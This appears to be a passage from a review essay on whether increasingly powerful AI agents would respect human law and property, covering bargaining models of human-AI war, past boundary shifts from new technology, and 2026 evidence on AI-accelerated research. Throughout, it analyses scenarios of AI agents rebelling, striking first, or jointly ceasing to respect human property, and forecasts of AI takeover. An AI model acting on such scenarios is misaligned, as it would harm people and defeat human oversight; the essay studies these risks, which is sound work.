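Robbers may not need to plot if their victims stand out clearly enough. Grace, who had come to think that law could restrain very powerful agents, saw this as the main danger to the law. If society is clearly divided into two groups, each member of the stronger group can guess that the others will take its side, so nobody has to risk being the first to suggest the robbery. A clear division also makes the robbery look like a special case, so members of the stronger group have less reason to fear being next, at least if no other division is equally obvious.

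The boundary between humans and AI agents could serve this purpose as well as the stream did for Friedman's two farmers. Grace thought people would be safer among many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendships across the boundary. She thought giving the two groups different laws from the start would be a terrible mistake.

Assadi doubts that the boundary is so dangerous. Most ways of dividing the world, including most natural ones, do not lead to war, and wars of extermination are rarer still. He blames those that do happen on either an irrational ideology or forces that people first built up to deter an enemy. He also asks why AI agents would not ally with some people against other alliances of AIs and people. One of his alternative focal points is giving property rights to skilled coordinators, which he thinks would be harder to establish if many kinds of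 AI exist. Skill at coordination comes in degrees, so nobody could say where the line should go, and an agent just above it would worry that the others might later raise it.

That is a good argument against a line based on skill, but not against a line between AI agents and humans, where few cases are doubtful. It also isn't very reassuring that most divisions stay peaceful, because many of them have separated groups that were about equally strong or needed each other.

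Assadi and Grace agree, however, that treating AI systems as property without rights would make the line more prominent. Assadi compares this status, which AI systems have now, to slavery, and notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. If AI agents wanted to rebel against their legal position, they could already tell from the law who was on their side.

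### Promises that will not last

Even if none of these conditions holds yet, people may expect AI agents to become much stronger soon. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies this case with a model of war that political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell developed. In this model, war destroys things both sides want, so if the two sides agree on who would probably win, they would always both prefer some division of the resources to fighting.

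For example, suppose two sides are dividing a pot worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both should accept any division that gives each more than 40. The model predicts war if they disagree about their chances, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war.

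A rapid shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose a new pot of 100 appears every period and the discount factor is 0.9, so all the pots together are worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war takes all of them, less the fifth the war destroys. Humans have a 70% chance of winning if they fight now, but only 20% from the next period on.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 800 = 560 to humans.
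- From the next period on, the AI side could get 64 per period on average by fighting, so it will not accept less. This leaves humans at most 36.
- Even if humans take the whole pot this period, peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 0.9 × 360 = 424 to them.

Humans would do better to fight at once. Both sides would prefer a promise to give humans 65 per period forever, which would be worth 650 to humans and 350 to the AI side, which expects only 240 from an immediate war. But humans know that the AI side would gain by breaking this promise once it had become stronger. The AI side may also foresee a human attack and strike first.

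Now suppose the same shift takes five periods, with the humans' chance falling by ten percentage points each time. Humans could take the whole pot for five periods and then 36 per period. This is worth about 622 to them, more than the 560 they could expect from fighting, and neither side would gain by starting a war at any point. The shift ends in the same place, but a deal is now possible because humans can collect compensation while they are still strong. Goldstein reports a similar argument by Fearon, that rational agents may be able to bargain through a continuous shift in power but not a sudden one.

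He expects sudden shifts in the balance of power, partly because AI systems sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and partly because they may increasingly improve themselves. Some of the most obvious bargains would also shift the balance, such as letting people keep an off-switch or letting AI systems improve themselves. A fast shift leaves the weakening side less time to find allies. He therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities.

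Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities, civilians or the land beyond a river because both sides had them and recognised them as limits. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so a rule against attacking them would protect only one side. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights a total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too, and without a shared boundary neither may be that confident.

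Goldstein's model covers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He does not apply it to much stronger ones, because they would lose too little in a war for bargaining to matter. The model also treats each side as a single agent. If humans and AI agents worked together in many rival groups, a general increase in AI capabilities might not shift power from one group to another.

### Boundaries that new technology overtook

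New capabilities have undermined settled boundaries before. In 1702 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek argued that a country's authority over the sea ended where its weapons could no longer reach, which became known as the cannon-shot rule. In 1782 the Italian writer Ferdinando Galiani proposed a fixed distance of three miles instead, and the United States provisionally adopted it in 1793, while Britain and France were at war.

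By the end of the nineteenth century, most maritime powers still kept the three-mile limit, even though guns could fire much farther. The number had become a focal point in its own right, and longer-range guns gave governments little reason to abandon it. Offshore oil drilling and larger fishing fleets gave them a much stronger reason. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf for the United States, and within two years Chile and Peru claimed waters out to 200 miles.

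Governments took until 1982 to agree on a replacement, and the treaty took effect only in 1994. It gave coastal states 12 nautical miles of territorial sea and control over resources out to 200. In the meantime, countries claimed different distances and sometimes used force to defend their claims. Iceland extended its fishing limits in stages from 4 miles to 200, and its patrol boats repeatedly clashed with British trawlers and the warships protecting them. Iceland was far weaker than Britain but largely got its way, partly because NATO needed its air base.

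Aircraft created a similar problem on land. An old common-law maxim held that whoever owned the soil also owned everything above it, up to the sky. Taken literally, this made every flight a trespass against each landowner beneath it. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but Congress didn't open the air above a minimum safe altitude to the public until 1926. Even then, nobody knew exactly what landowners still owned below that height.

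The US Supreme Court addressed this in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Military aircraft using an airport in North Carolina had been flying 83 feet above the Causbys' chicken farm, and about 150 frightened chickens had died flying into walls. The court held that the old maxim had no place in the modern world. But it also ruled that landowners own at least as much of the air as they can use, and that the government had to pay the Causbys because its flights were so low and frequent. In the 43 years between the Wright brothers' flight and this decision, pilots mostly flew without asking, most landowners put up with it, and state legislatures and lower courts worked out partial rules.

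In both cases, people replaced a boundary without abandoning the wider system of property or sovereignty. They had decades to do it because the new technology did not make anyone strong enough to ignore everyone else. Airlines still needed airports, customers and courts, and most landowners gave up only air they had never used. The cases are therefore some reason for optimism about growth in capabilities that many people share, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could change who holds power before a court had heard the first case about it.

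### How fast AI is improving

The traditional argument for a sudden change is that AI could improve the software that makes AI work, and the improved AI could then improve it faster. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this process with a parameter r, which Assadi explains as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. If r is 2 and efficiency first doubles in 12 months, the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. In the model, all later doublings happen within about three and a half years of the start, although physical limits would end the process at some point. If r is 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, which Davidson and Eth call a software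 intelligence explosion, and slows down when r is below 1.

Assadi finds the existing estimates of r very noisy. He most trusts the estimate from computer chess, which is also the lowest, because researchers had a continuous record of changes to a leading chess program. In other fields with good records, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, though estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He thinks r in recent AI research is about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But AI companies have also been adding computing power and data, and during a software explosion they would have no time to build many more chips or collect much new data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5% to 10%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also criticizes the data and models behind the estimates, but finds some uncertain evidence that r is above 1.

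Davidson expects a larger effect. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he and his co-author guess that an explosion would be about 60% likely to fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to fit in more than ten. At ten years of progress per year, the four years Sweden spent preparing to drive on the right would cover 40 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

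The best recent evidence of how fast capabilities are growing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

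The exact figure depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and says that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR based its conclusions partly on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

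Doubling the pace of overall progress would require far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

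None of this measures r directly. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the assessment cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips, and Assadi's low estimate depends on that question. But according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Another part of Assadi's case now looks weaker. He expected AI to enter the economy gradually because, as he wrote in a post last edited in January 2026, it could not yet replace even junior programmers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. It adds that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and may never do so. Even so, a 5% to 10% chance of an explosion now looks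 too low.

Institutions may also be slow to notice such a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

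*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how forecasters reacted to METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. Such forecasts can weaken norms even if they turn out wrong, because an agent that believes them has less reason to protect its standing in a social order it expects to end soon.

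### Growth in many agents or in one

How evenly capabilities grow matters more than how fast. Suppose 100 agents each have 1% of the world's capabilities, and each doubles its capabilities every month. After a year, each is about 4,000 times more capable but still has 1% of the total. An agent that tried to rob another would face the same odds against the other 99 as before, and would have far more to lose.

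If only one of them grows this fast while the others together grow by 10% a year, it will outweigh all the rest in about seven months. If it doubled every year instead, this would take almost eight years, which might give the others time to notice, form alliances or insist on limits.

Some evidence suggests that capability growth is spreading. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported about their own progress. But the companies keep stronger models than the ones they release, and use far more computing power than outsiders can. Anthropic's redactions may slow its competitors, which could reduce the pressure to race. But they also make it harder for everyone else to see how quickly power is shifting, and so to agree on a response in time.

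Assadi thinks AI agents would be more likely to rob people if they suddenly confronted human society as a powerful and clearly separate society, and less likely if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organisations that also included people. Even in the second case, if many AI agents quickly became more capable, people would hold a shrinking share of the world's capabilities. People could then keep their property only while enough of those agents still had a reason to defend it. Variety among the agents would help only if they had different goals. If thousands of firms ran copies of the same model, the copies might all decide to stop respecting human property at the same moment, even though they had different employers.
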